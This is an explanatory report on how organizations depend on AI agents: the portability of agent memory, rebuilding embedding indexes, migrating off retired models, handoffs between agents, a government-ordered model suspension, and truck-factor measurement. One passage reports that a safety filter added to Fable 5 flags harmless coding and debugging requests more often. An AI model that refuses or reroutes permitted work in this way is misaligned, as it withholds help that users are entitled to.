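If an agent starts handling every supplier problem at a wholesaler, buyers will ask the agent instead of their colleagues. The agent's saved notes will then hold knowledge that people used to remember, and buyers may forget which colleague knew what. Before replacing the agent, the wholesaler has to find out what those notes contain and whether anyone else can use them.

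### How an agent remembers

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model does not learn from its conversations. An agent therefore remembers only what its harness saves and puts back into the context window.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent handles supplier exceptions, the deliveries and invoices that do not match what the company ordered. The dairy delivers 80 crates of milk instead of 100 because a lorry broke down. The agent claims a credit for the missing 20 and buys them elsewhere. Its memory of this case might develop as follows:

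1. The harness saves a session log with the agent's messages, its actions and their results.
2. A model summarizes the log in a note: "Dairy 20 crates short on 3 March, lorry broke down, credit claimed."
3. A program cuts the log into passages and adds them to a searchable index.
4. The next time the dairy delivers short, the harness searches the index and puts the best matches into the context window.
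5. After five such cases, the model replaces its five notes with one: "Dairy often delivers short, order spare milk."
6. The harness eventually deletes the old logs to save space, or leaves them where no search finds them.

The merged note in step 5 no longer mentions the lorry, so the agent may keep ordering spare milk after the dairy has bought a new lorry. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that even a successful repair can leave an agent with a lesson that is too general. An agent that saves a lesson immediately can reuse it sooner but has little evidence for it. Waiting allows more checks.

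Notes can also drop out of use without anyone deleting them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes notes for itself, but Anthropic says the agent loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of a session.

### What people can read and take away

The simplest form of agent memory is an instruction file, a plain text file that tells an agent how to work on a project. People usually write it. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. OpenAI's Codex and GitLab Duo read AGENTS.md, according to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026). A skill is a written procedure for a recurring job, such as claiming a credit, sometimes with a script attached. Agents also use session logs, retrieval stores, and memory that a provider such as OpenAI keeps on its own systems.

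| Kind of memory | Can people read it? | Can the organization export it? | Can another model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Yes | Yes, by copying the file | Yes, if its harness loads the file |
| Skill | Yes, though scripts require some programming knowledge | Yes, by copying the files | Yes, if it has the tools the skill needs |
| Session log | Yes, but there may be too much to read | Depends on who stores it | Yes, as text |
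| Retrieval store | The text, but not the index | Yes, if the organization controls the store | The text, but the index only with the same embedding model |
| Provider-held memory | Often only a summary | Depends on the provider and plan | Only what the export contains |

Most of this memory is ordinary text, but it can be hard to move because each harness has its own rules for what to save, where to put it and when to load it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that moving an agent to another harness means rewriting these rules or translating its files by hand. A developer who uses three coding agents on one project may have useful lessons spread across three sets of notes.

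### Why a new embedding model needs a new index

An agent searching for the exact words "missing milk" would miss a note about "short deliveries". Many retrieval stores therefore search by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The same model turns the agent's question into an embedding, and the store returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

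Real lists often have a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough to show how this works:

| Text | Old embedding model | New embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Question: "Why is milk missing?" | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Note on the dairy's short deliveries | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Note on duplicate invoices | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) |

A common measure of closeness between two lists a and b is:

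similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

With the old model, the question scores 0.99 against the dairy note and 0.35 against the invoice note, so the agent gets the right one. The new model works equally well on its own but arranges the numbers differently. If the wholesaler uses it for questions and leaves the old model's lists in the index, the scores swap and the agent gets the invoice note. No error message appears, because both models produce lists of the same length.

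Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested the effect of upgrading between two versions of one embedding model, both of which produce 1,024 numbers per passage. Agents answered 42.6% of questions correctly with the old index, 47.5% with half the passages converted, and 54.5% with a fully rebuilt index. The partial upgrade therefore produced less than half the gain of the full one.

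Rebuilding is easy if the wholesaler has kept the text, because a program only has to run every passage through the new model. Rebuilding cost Goyal and Ray about a cent for each history they tested. Without the text, the new model has nothing to convert, and the old lists do not reliably preserve the wording. The wholesaler could keep using the old embedding model, but even a successful search would return no text for the agent to read.

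The wholesaler can replace the language model that reads the results and keep the same index, as long as the embedding model doesn't change. Keeping the embedding model may not be possible if one provider supplies both models.

### Can one model use another's notes?

Goyal and Ray also tested what happens when a new model is given an old model's memory. They wrote 48 artificial work histories and asked 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so the models could not have learned them in training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions using different kinds of memory.

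| What the model read | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 71.2% | 91.1% |
| Passages found by search | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Notes it wrote itself | 37.6% | 47.2% |
| Notes the other model wrote | 47.5% | 33.9% |
| Records in a fixed format, filled in by itself | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Records in a fixed format, filled in by the other model | 84.5% | 98.8% |

Qwen did much worse with Llama's notes than with its own, but Llama did better with Qwen's, probably because Qwen took better notes. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. The researchers traced about 80% of the accuracy lost with notes to the writing stage, and rewriting the notes in the new reader's style did not help. This suggests that the notes lacked information every reader needed, rather than being written in a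 private code that only their author understood.

Other studies suggest that some memories are more useful to the model that wrote them than to other models. *MemCollab* (2026) found that an agent can do worse with lessons from another model's attempts than with lessons from its own, although lessons drawn from comparing both models' attempts worked best. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) argues that the same stored text can help one model and confuse another. These studies concern advice on how to solve problems, which may depend more on a model's strengths than a simple fact such as a delivery date does.

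The fixed-format records moved almost perfectly, but the researchers had designed the format around the events in their histories. The wholesaler could use such a format to record the supplier, the quantity missing and the credit claimed, but a buyer's reason for tolerating a supplier's lateness might not fit any field.

An organization that keeps the original history may be able to repair the notes a new model inherits. When the researchers tried to repair inherited notes using only the notes, the new model never regained 90% of the accuracy it got from fresh notes. With the full history, Qwen did so in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it reached its output limit before finishing. Both models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably write better notes, but no model can restore a fact that the notes omit if the history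 is gone.

### Instructions that agents follow too well

Studies have found that instruction files help less than their popularity suggests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that more than 60,000 public GitHub projects include such a file, but that the files did not significantly improve coding agents' results. The agents followed the instructions closely and did more testing and exploring. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) summarizes the same study more negatively, reporting that success rates generally fell and costs rose by more than 20%. Both accounts can be true if the drops in success rates were too small to rule out chance.

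*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested agents from two providers on real code changes, giving them no instruction file, the whole file, or shorter files they could open when needed. The choice made no clear difference. Most failures happened because the agents could not write the required code, and knowing more about the project would not have helped. The study also cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files made agents faster, so the files may save effort even where they do not improve results.

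These experiments are weak evidence about the wholesaler's agent. A coding agent can often work out a project's conventions from the code, so a file that repeats them is redundant, but the wholesaler's agent can't learn from an invoice that the cheese supplier has ten extra days to deliver.

Agents' obedience becomes a problem when an instruction goes out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) uses "stale instruction" to mean one that stays in the file after it stops being correct, such as a test command that no longer works. It reports that when researchers set up conflicts between an instruction and the code, agents followed the instruction. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) states the same result in its title. A person who still knew the project might notice that the file was wrong, but a team with a lot of comprehension debt may have no such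 person.

Notes that a model writes about its users also go out of date and can contradict one another. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose saved memories included both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that revises ChatGPT's memory in the background. The system can update a note that someone is going to Singapore in July to say that they went, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*.

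Automatic revision can also introduce errors, so an organization needs earlier versions to check against. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for agents on its platform, describes a store that keeps every version of a memory. A company can restore an old entry, but somebody must first notice that the new one is wrong. There is less evidence on corrupted entries. To check their test set-up, Goyal and Ray deliberately damaged the stored memory and required accuracy to fall further as the damage increased, but they did not test whether an agent would notice the damage.

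### What providers let customers export in late 2026

How much memory customers could take with them depended heavily on the product and plan. Anthropic offered the most for agents that run on its platform. Their memories are files that developers can export, and a log shows which agent and session produced each one, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Claude app users can view their memory and copy the text, according to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*.

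ChatGPT users with personal accounts could download their chat history and other account data. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* states that this self-service export was not available to Business, Enterprise or Healthcare customers. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu accounts could instead access logs of their organization's conversations, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. The log service kept data for only 30 days, so a company that wanted three years of logs would have had to download them at least every 30 days throughout that period. An older OpenAI announcement lists memories among the data administrators could retrieve.

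Memory includes what the system has inferred from chats as well as the chat history itself. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details. MemoryPlugin's *Claude vs ChatGPT vs Gemini Memory*, a comparison by a vendor of memory tools, found no dedicated way to export ChatGPT's memory. It lists Takeout, Google's general download service, as the way to export Gemini's.

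Google also lets Gemini users import memory and chats from other services. As of April 2026, this was available only for personal accounts and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. A company moving its staff to Gemini therefore could not use it.

Google and Anthropic transfer memory by having the user ask the old service to list what it remembers and paste the answer into the new one. In the prompt Anthropic suggests, the user tells the old service not to summarize or omit anything and to confirm that the list is complete, but the user has no independent way to check that confirmation. The new service then extracts what it identifies as important. Anthropic calls its imports experimental and warns that they may not always work.

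### Three years of supplier exceptions

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has handled supplier exceptions for three years, and the company now wants to switch providers. The company has kept its own copies of the files and logs. The new agent would get most of the written material, but not everything that made the old one useful.

| What the old agent used or did | What the new agent gets |
|---|---|
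| A rule that a buyer must approve any price more than 5% above the contract | The rule, in the instruction file |
| A procedure for claiming credits | The procedure, but its script needs access to the same accounting system |
| Logs of 4,000 past cases | The text, with a new index |
| A note giving the cheese supplier ten extra days | The note, but not the reason for it |
| The old provider's memory of how each buyer likes to work | Whatever the export shows |
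| A habit of asking for a photo of the signed delivery note | Nothing, unless someone finds it in the logs |

Priya agreed to the ten extra days by phone after a fire at the supplier's cold store. She told the agent about the extra days but not the fire. The supplier has since rebuilt the store, so the allowance should have ended, but neither agent has the information to work that out. Changing providers did not cause this loss, because the old agent was never told the reason for the extra days.

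The habit of requesting photos disappeared with the old agent. The instruction file includes the line "check short deliveries carefully", and the old model followed it partly by asking the supplier for a photo of the signed delivery note. It did this every time but never recorded it as a rule. Given the same instruction, the new model checks the order twice instead. Suppliers begin to dispute its claims, and the buyers cannot explain why because they never knew about the photos. Copying the instruction could not preserve the habit, because the habit also depended on how the old model interpreted the instruction.

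The wholesaler could find such habits by testing the new agent on past cases, but it would have to compare each step as well as the final decision, and do so before it lost access to the old agent. Interviewees in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* found that a provider's update to its model can change a coding agent's habits even when the customer changes nothing. Some habits are better lost. The same interviewees found that rules they had written to make up for an older model's weaknesses held back its stronger successor.

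### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Those interviewees also found that their agents could retrieve only what people had written down, so they missed unstated knowledge such as the reasons for a design or an old constraint. One interviewee would normally ask the developer why the code was written a certain way, "but the model has no way to ask." Giving the agent more of the project's files did not solve the problem and could make the important information harder to find.

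An organization can have its agents ask for knowledge they lack. Some teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* had their agents pause at that point so that a developer could find the right colleague and turn the answer into instructions. In the survey, 83.5% of respondents rated this as effective. It works only while somebody still has the answer and others know who that is. After three years of sending every question to the agent, the wholesaler's buyers may no longer know that Priya handled the cheese supplier, and she may have left.

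But Priya would have taken her knowledge with her anyway. Most companies never record why they treat one supplier differently from another, because nobody has time. An agent logs its work without extra effort from anyone. If Dana had asked an agent to double the dairy's orders, the log would at least show when she asked, and perhaps why. A new employee can search three years of such logs in minutes, whereas a departing colleague might spend one afternoon explaining the job. One team in the same study had already reconstructed useful project knowledge from old records.

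This argument is strongest where the alternative is no record, as with Dana's spreadsheet. It is weaker where the agent replaces experienced people who would have stayed, since they also know things that never came up in a session. The wholesaler would be safest with both the agent and experienced staff, for example if Priya still handled some exceptions herself and occasionally read the agent's notes. She would probably have noticed that the cheese supplier still had its ten extra days. The agent could also have asked her the reason for the extra days when she first mentioned them, and she could have answered in one sentence.

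## Depending on AI agents in general and depending on one AI system

A wholesaler that keeps its own copies of its agent's notes and logs can hand most of the agent's work to another provider's system, but it may still have no buyer on staff who could do that work without AI. How dependent an organization is therefore varies with whether it would lose one AI system or all AI agents.

### Four levels of dependence

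| What the organization loses | Likely replacement | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| One model version | A newer version from the same provider | The model's name in the settings, and perhaps some instructions |
| One provider | Another provider's model | The same, plus accounts, permissions and any memory the old provider holds |
| One harness with its accumulated memory | Another harness | Tools, skills, saved notes and the rules for loading them |
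| AI agents of any kind | People | What the staff know about the system, and probably how many of them there are |

In every case, someone also has to check that the replacement works. The levels can overlap. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the models it normally runs, so a company that uses Claude Code usually needs a new harness too if it leaves Anthropic. A company whose harness works with several providers' models can keep that harness when it switches.

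The wholesaler could depend heavily on having some agent but very little on its current model. Suppose agents have written and maintained its online shop for two years. The code is in a common programming language, the tests are good, and all the records are plain text files. The shop's two engineers can move the agent to a newer model in an afternoon and to another provider's model in a week. But neither of them has read much of the code, and without any agent they would need months to learn it well enough to change how the shop calculates tax.

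A company can also depend on one AI system without depending on AI agents in general. Its engineers may know their code thoroughly and use a model they have fine-tuned to write routine parts of it. If the provider withdraws that model, they lose months of tuning, but they can go on working by hand.

### Replacing a retired model

Providers regularly force customers to change model versions by shutting old ones down. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days. Kim searched public GitHub projects for code changes that moved an application off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. Most of the 3,933 changes Kim analyzed, all of which concerned models already shut down, were small.

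| Type of application | Changes found | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts to a model | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Uses an agent or tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Searches a retrieval store | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

The differences between the last three rows are uncertain. Two people checked a sample of 300 matches by hand and found that only 62% were real migrations. In the real migrations, agent, retrieval and fine-tuned applications all needed changes to eight or nine files. The agent applications are programs that contain an agent, such as a support bot that can look up orders, and their code is not necessarily maintained by agents.

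Even small changes often came late. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of them after the model's shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. In the hand-checked sample, 40% of the real migrations after a shutdown were repairs to a live application, and 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure. The sample therefore only partly supports the statement in the paper's abstract that these applications had already started failing.

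Longer notice seems to help developers switch before a shutdown. Developers made 97% of the changes away from Claude 3.5 Haiku after its shutdown, which came with 62 days' notice. The figure was 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, whose shutdown came with a year's notice. Moving off the Assistants API meant rewriting code rather than changing a model name, which may also have made people plan ahead.

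Only 8% of the changes that named a new model moved to another provider, while 16% added a second provider alongside the first. These figures are weak evidence of how hard it is to change providers, because most developers took a newer model from the same company. Some developers try to make such changes easier by sending all requests through a separate software layer that works with several models. Kim concludes that such a layer makes the change smaller but no more timely. The evidence supports only the point about timing, since projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines and those without one added eight. Larger projects may be more likely to have a layer, which could explain the difference.

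### The cost of checking a replacement

Counting edited lines misses most of the work of replacing the model that makes a program's decisions. A developer can change a model's name in a minute and then spend weeks finding out whether the new model makes acceptable decisions. Only 4.5% of the commit messages in Kim's study mention a set of tests for checking this. Failures can also be hard to notice. After its model disappeared, one application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its error handling returned that answer when requests failed.

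The software company Verint did much more checking when it had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers questions for customer support staff. The service handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes how the company chose among 11 models that had passed its checks on cost, privacy and licensing. Verint dropped two that could not keep to the required output format, three whose answers did not reliably beat the old model's, and one that was too slow. Of the remaining five, it chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for questions about files. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the best answers, but it cost more and was not available in every region.

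To judge correctness, three people graded 146 answers together and had to agree on rules for borderline cases as they went. They used these grades to test several automatic judges. On the company's own questions, the best judge approved about 90.5% of the correct answers, but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. If p is the share of a model's answers that are correct, the judge's approval rate is:

approval rate = 0.905 × p + 0.375 × (1 − p)

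If the judge approved 85% of one model's answers and 70% of another's, the first model would be right about 90% of the time and the second about 61%. The true difference would be 28 points, almost twice the 15-point gap in approval rates. Casey and colleagues used a fuller version of this correction that also accounts for the small number of graded answers.

Verint's old instructions worked well with the new model, and attempts to improve them brought no clear benefit. Other companies have had to rewrite theirs. Tursio sells a search program that turns questions about a company's data into database queries. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the program's instructions passed all its tests with GPT-4-32k but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. One kind of error was treating a column called TIMES_LATE as a time. Rewritten instructions raised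 GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%. Tursio had meanwhile moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then retired with three months' notice, so the company had to migrate again.

Verint says it has faced such a change roughly every 12 months, and it has more than a dozen products that use language models. Replacing a maintenance agent would probably take even more checking. A reviewer can compare a support answer with its source documents, but a repair that passes today's tests may not cause trouble until someone changes the code again.

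### Taking over another agent's work

A successor that takes over in the middle of a task has to make sense of half-finished edits, while one that starts between tasks inherits finished code. KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effort this takes in *Handoff Debt*. They had Qwen3.6-27B start 75 programming tasks that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours, and interrupted it at up to three points in each, such as after its first edit or first test result. This produced 181 unfinished runs. Three models then took over each run, sometimes with only the code and sometimes also with the full log, a written summary or notes in a fixed format, for a total of 2,172 takeovers.

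The table shows the median number of events in a takeover, where an event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| Successor | Code only | Code and full log | Code and summary | Code and fixed-format notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99 | 41 | 53 | 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49 | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 175 | 73 | 123 | 125 |

In the first row, Qwen took over from itself and still needed more than twice as many events without the log. Losing the record of the work therefore creates extra work even when the model stays the same. The records had a smaller effect on success rates. The full log raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points, while either kind of notes produced a clear gain only for Devstral. In 61 of the 181 runs, the code was already correct at the handoff, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it.

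The log of a weaker model can mislead a stronger one. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied what happens when a user switches models partway through a task, using 58,000 runs on 500 tasks. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol. They measured how much of the stronger model's advantage survived the switch:

share recovered = (success after the switch − weaker model's success) ÷ (stronger model's success − weaker model's success)

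On the tasks where a switch occurred, Haiku alone solved 60.7%, Opus alone solved 79.2%, and Opus continuing Haiku's work solved 69.2%. Averaged over seven switching points, Opus recovered 47% of the gap between the two models' solve rates. Sol recovered 36% when it took over from Luna. Deleting the weaker model's log but keeping its edited code raised these shares to 64% for Opus and 84% for Sol, so the stronger models did better without the weaker models' reasoning.

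Having Opus continue Haiku's work with the full log cost an average of $1.61 per task, compared with $0.90 for abandoning Haiku's attempt and starting again with Opus. The researchers did not run these restarts, but assumed they would succeed as often as Opus normally does. For the GPT pair, continuing was cheaper than restarting, at $0.36 against $0.51, but solved fewer tasks. Logs were useful, however, when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. Deleting the log cut the share recovered from 50% to 28% for Claude and from 79% to 53% for GPT.

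The studies differ in ways that could explain why logs helped in one and sometimes hurt in the other. KC and Budathoki used models of roughly similar size and told the successor to treat the log as evidence to check. Ganz and colleagues passed the whole conversation to a model that was much stronger or weaker than the one before. A company that replaces an old agent with a better one might therefore do better to keep the old logs for reference than to load them all into the new agent's context window. Both studies cover single tasks, which take far less work to restart than a codebase that agents have developed for three years.

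A new model may also rewrite more code than its task requires. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write their own versions of functions from projects in the programming language Rust. They kept the versions that passed the tests, then asked every model to make the same change to each one. In one case, a model editing another model's function also needlessly renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td".

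The researchers scored each edit from 0 (the smallest edit any of the five models made on that task) to 1 (the largest). Qwen3.5 35B averaged 0.24 on its own code and 0.38 on code by Olmo3 7B. The four openly available models made larger edits to other models' code than to their own in 14 of 16 comparisons, though only seven of these differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only commercial model, showed no such pattern. The paper's claim that models edit their own code "up to 14% less" appears to refer to the 0.14 difference between Qwen's two scores, and does not mean that they changed 14% fewer characters. The models succeeded in writing different sets of functions, so the comparisons do not cover exactly the same tasks.

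Asking for the smallest possible edit did not reliably help, but Zhong and colleagues halved the size of Olmo3 7B's edits by training it with a reward for small, correct changes. If stronger agents also rewrite each other's code, every change of model would give people more to review and make some of their knowledge of the code outdated.

### How harnesses come to fit their models

The software around a model, called a harness, also contains assumptions about how that model behaves. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 11 harnesses. These harnesses supply tools and context, control which actions are allowed, and may also coordinate several agents or accept add-ons. Any of these parts can suit one model better than another.

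A mismatch can stop work. *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, includes a reply attributing an error to how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formatted its thinking steps. Users who hit the error could not continue that conversation and had to start a new one or choose another model. Verint had a milder mismatch when Qwen3-32B did not produce the format Verint's product needed. The company fixed it by adding examples to the instructions.

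Other mismatches develop slowly. Suppose an early model lost track of large changes, so the wholesaler's engineers set their harness to split every job into steps of at most three files. A later model could handle the whole job at once, but the harness still splits it, and the model writes the same helper function in several steps.

The wholesaler might not even have chosen the later model, because providers sometimes update the model behind a service themselves. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* calls the effect on customers' agents "change nothing, change everything". Many providers let customers request a dated version of a model, which protects them from these updates until the provider retires that version. Practitioners also try to separate the parts of a harness that any model will need, such as quick ways to verify its work, from those that make up for one model's weaknesses.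 In the survey, 67.9% of respondents rated this effective.

Competition is making it easier to switch harnesses. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex includes a tool for importing sessions and settings from Claude Code, and that nine of the 11 harnesses read skills in the same file format. OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Google's Gemini CLI as interchangeable components.

Much of a harness may also be easy to do without. Mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines, has reported scores on a standard coding benchmark in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is rough because the developers reported the scores themselves and used different models. A company would probably find the permissions, saved memory and connections to its own systems hardest to replace, and a coding benchmark barely tests these.

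### What happened when access stopped

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model and to a related one, Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Grounded*, from the newsletter AI Central, reported that by 9:59 p.m. requests to the models returned errors directing users to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

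General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after an interruption of almost three weeks. Anthropic's other models had remained available, so customers had an obvious substitute they could use with the same accounts. Anthropic's statements do not include how many customers switched, how long switching took or what failed in the meantime.

The suspension was a mild test because hardly anyone could have come to depend on a model within three days. A program that ran on Fable 5 on 12 June had probably used an older model a week earlier, and its developers could switch back. If Anthropic had withdrawn a model that customers had built on for two years, those customers would have had to do the kind of checking that Verint did.

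Fable 5 was also somewhat different when it came back. To address the government's concern, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks certain cybersecurity requests, notifies the user and sends the requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A customer whose harness still requested Fable 5 could therefore get some answers from Opus 4.8 without changing anything.

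An intermediary can cut off a model too. LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers, announced in *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* that it had stopped offering the model over "a usage-policy matter with Anthropic". The gateway skipped Fable 5 when customers let it choose a model, and returned an error when they requested Fable 5 by name. Letting the gateway choose keeps an application running, but the application's owner still has to check whether the substitute does the job well enough.

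A fault at one provider can affect several of its models at once. On 24 August 2026, a problem at Anthropic caused errors for Opus 5 and Fable 5 in Cursor for a little over three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 5* (2026), a copy of Cursor's status reports. Some users' agents may have failed partway through their work. Switching between those two models would not have helped, but switching to another provider's model might have. Three hours without an agent does little harm to a team adding a feature, but it could be a serious problem for the engineer whose checkout service fails at 2:14 a.m.

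An organization can protect itself further by keeping a model it can run on its own machines. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3-32B, Verint's main choice, so an organization with a copy and suitable computers can keep using it after a provider stops offering it. This protects against losing a version or a provider, but leaves the organization just as dependent on AI.

### Working without any agent

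None of these interruptions took away every agent, so they do not show how well organizations would manage with people alone. To find out, researchers would have to watch people do their usual work without AI, which some people refuse to do. In 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, lost participants for this reason in a follow-up to its study of programmers' productivity.

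Programmers who refuse to work without AI may still be able to. They may refuse because the work would be slower or duller, or because the researchers pay too little for the extra hours. Some of the people who left might have struggled without AI, but their refusal alone doesn't show which ones.

Refusals also distort the results from those who stay. Suppose researchers ask 20 programmers to change a system by hand and eight decline. The other 12 take five hours on average, compared with three hours with an agent. The eight who declined might also have needed five hours, or as many as 20. If the people who rely most on agents are the likeliest to decline, the study will underestimate the whole group's dependence.

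Engineers' unwillingness to work without agents still matters to an employer. A company could order them to work by hand during an emergency, but some might leave if the arrangement lasted for months. People who always choose to use an agent also get less practice working without one and may eventually lose the ability to do so, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators.

An organization could test its dependence on AI more directly by having engineers make a few real changes to its systems without AI, then comparing how long the changes take with how long it could wait for them. Switching models does not test this, because agents can do much of the work of switching too. In Kim's study, 43% of the matched code changes listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author.

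## Measuring who understands a system: the truck factor

Having engineers change a system by hand shows whether they can manage without agents, but it takes time away from other work. An organization can estimate this with less work from its version history, which records who changed each file and when. The best-known such estimate is the truck factor, also called the bus factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue.

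The worry that a project depends too much on one person, which companies call key-person risk, is older than the term "truck factor". In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a made-up report of the death of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, to the Python mailing list. The employee had just been to a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

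### How the algorithm works

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, turned the idea into a procedure that a program can run on a project's history:

1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation and other people's libraries.
2. Combine accounts that belong to the same person.
3. Collect every change to each file.
4. Score each developer's authorship of each file, and decide who counts as an author.
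5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeat until more than half the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

The score in step 4 is the degree of authorship, or DOA:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, AC is the number that everyone else has made, and ln is the natural logarithm. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

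Suppose Maya created a file that handles refunds and has changed it five times, while Tom has changed it three times:

Maya: 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 5 − 0.321 × ln 4 = 4.77

Tom: 3.293 + 0.164 × 3 − 0.321 × ln 6 = 3.21

Tom's score is below 3.293 and only 67% of Maya's, so Maya is the sole author. Tom would need five changes to count as an author too.

Avelino and colleagues ran the procedure on 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was 1 for 34% of them and 2 for another 31%. The highest was 57, for the Linux kernel. The researchers then asked the projects' developers about the results. Among projects whose developers gave a clear answer, those at 84% agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found the main developers, but those at only 53% agreed that losing those people would cause trouble. Most of those who disagreed said somebody else could take over.

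They may have been too optimistic. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün et al., 2022) cites a count of 1,932 open-source projects, 16% of which had lost all their key developers. Other people took over in only 41% of those cases, although some of the abandoned projects may no longer have been needed.

The number also depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with AI. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included the thousands of short installation recipes volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they excluded them. *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis* (Lisan and Norris, 2024) applied four methods to Hypre, a mathematical library, and got 5, 10, 12 and 29. Hypre's principal developers thought the project could lose three key people and continue successfully.

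### Who gets credit for an agent's files

Suppose Maya, Tom and Lena maintain a repository of 20 files. They wrote eight by hand, and a coding agent wrote the other 12. Each engineer merged four of the agent's files. To keep the example simple, each file has at most one author.

| Who gets credit for the agent's 12 files | Files credited to Maya, Tom and Lena | Files credited to the agent | Share of files with an author | Truck factor |
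|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer who merged them | 7, 7 and 6 | 0 | 100%, then 65% without Maya and 30% without Tom as well | 2 |
| The agent, as one developer | 3, 3 and 2 | 12 | 100%, then 40% without the agent | 1 |
| Nobody | 3, 3 and 2 | 0 | 40% before anyone leaves | 0 |

A truck factor of 0 means that the project is already in the state that departures would otherwise cause, and Naur would have called it dead. The gap between the rules is wider for larger teams. If ten engineers had equal shares of both the handwritten and the merged files, crediting the agent's files to whoever merged them would give a truck factor of 6, while the other two rules would still give 1 or 0. A tool could also leave out the agent's files and report a truck factor of 2 from the eight handwritten files alone, as if the engineers understood everything.

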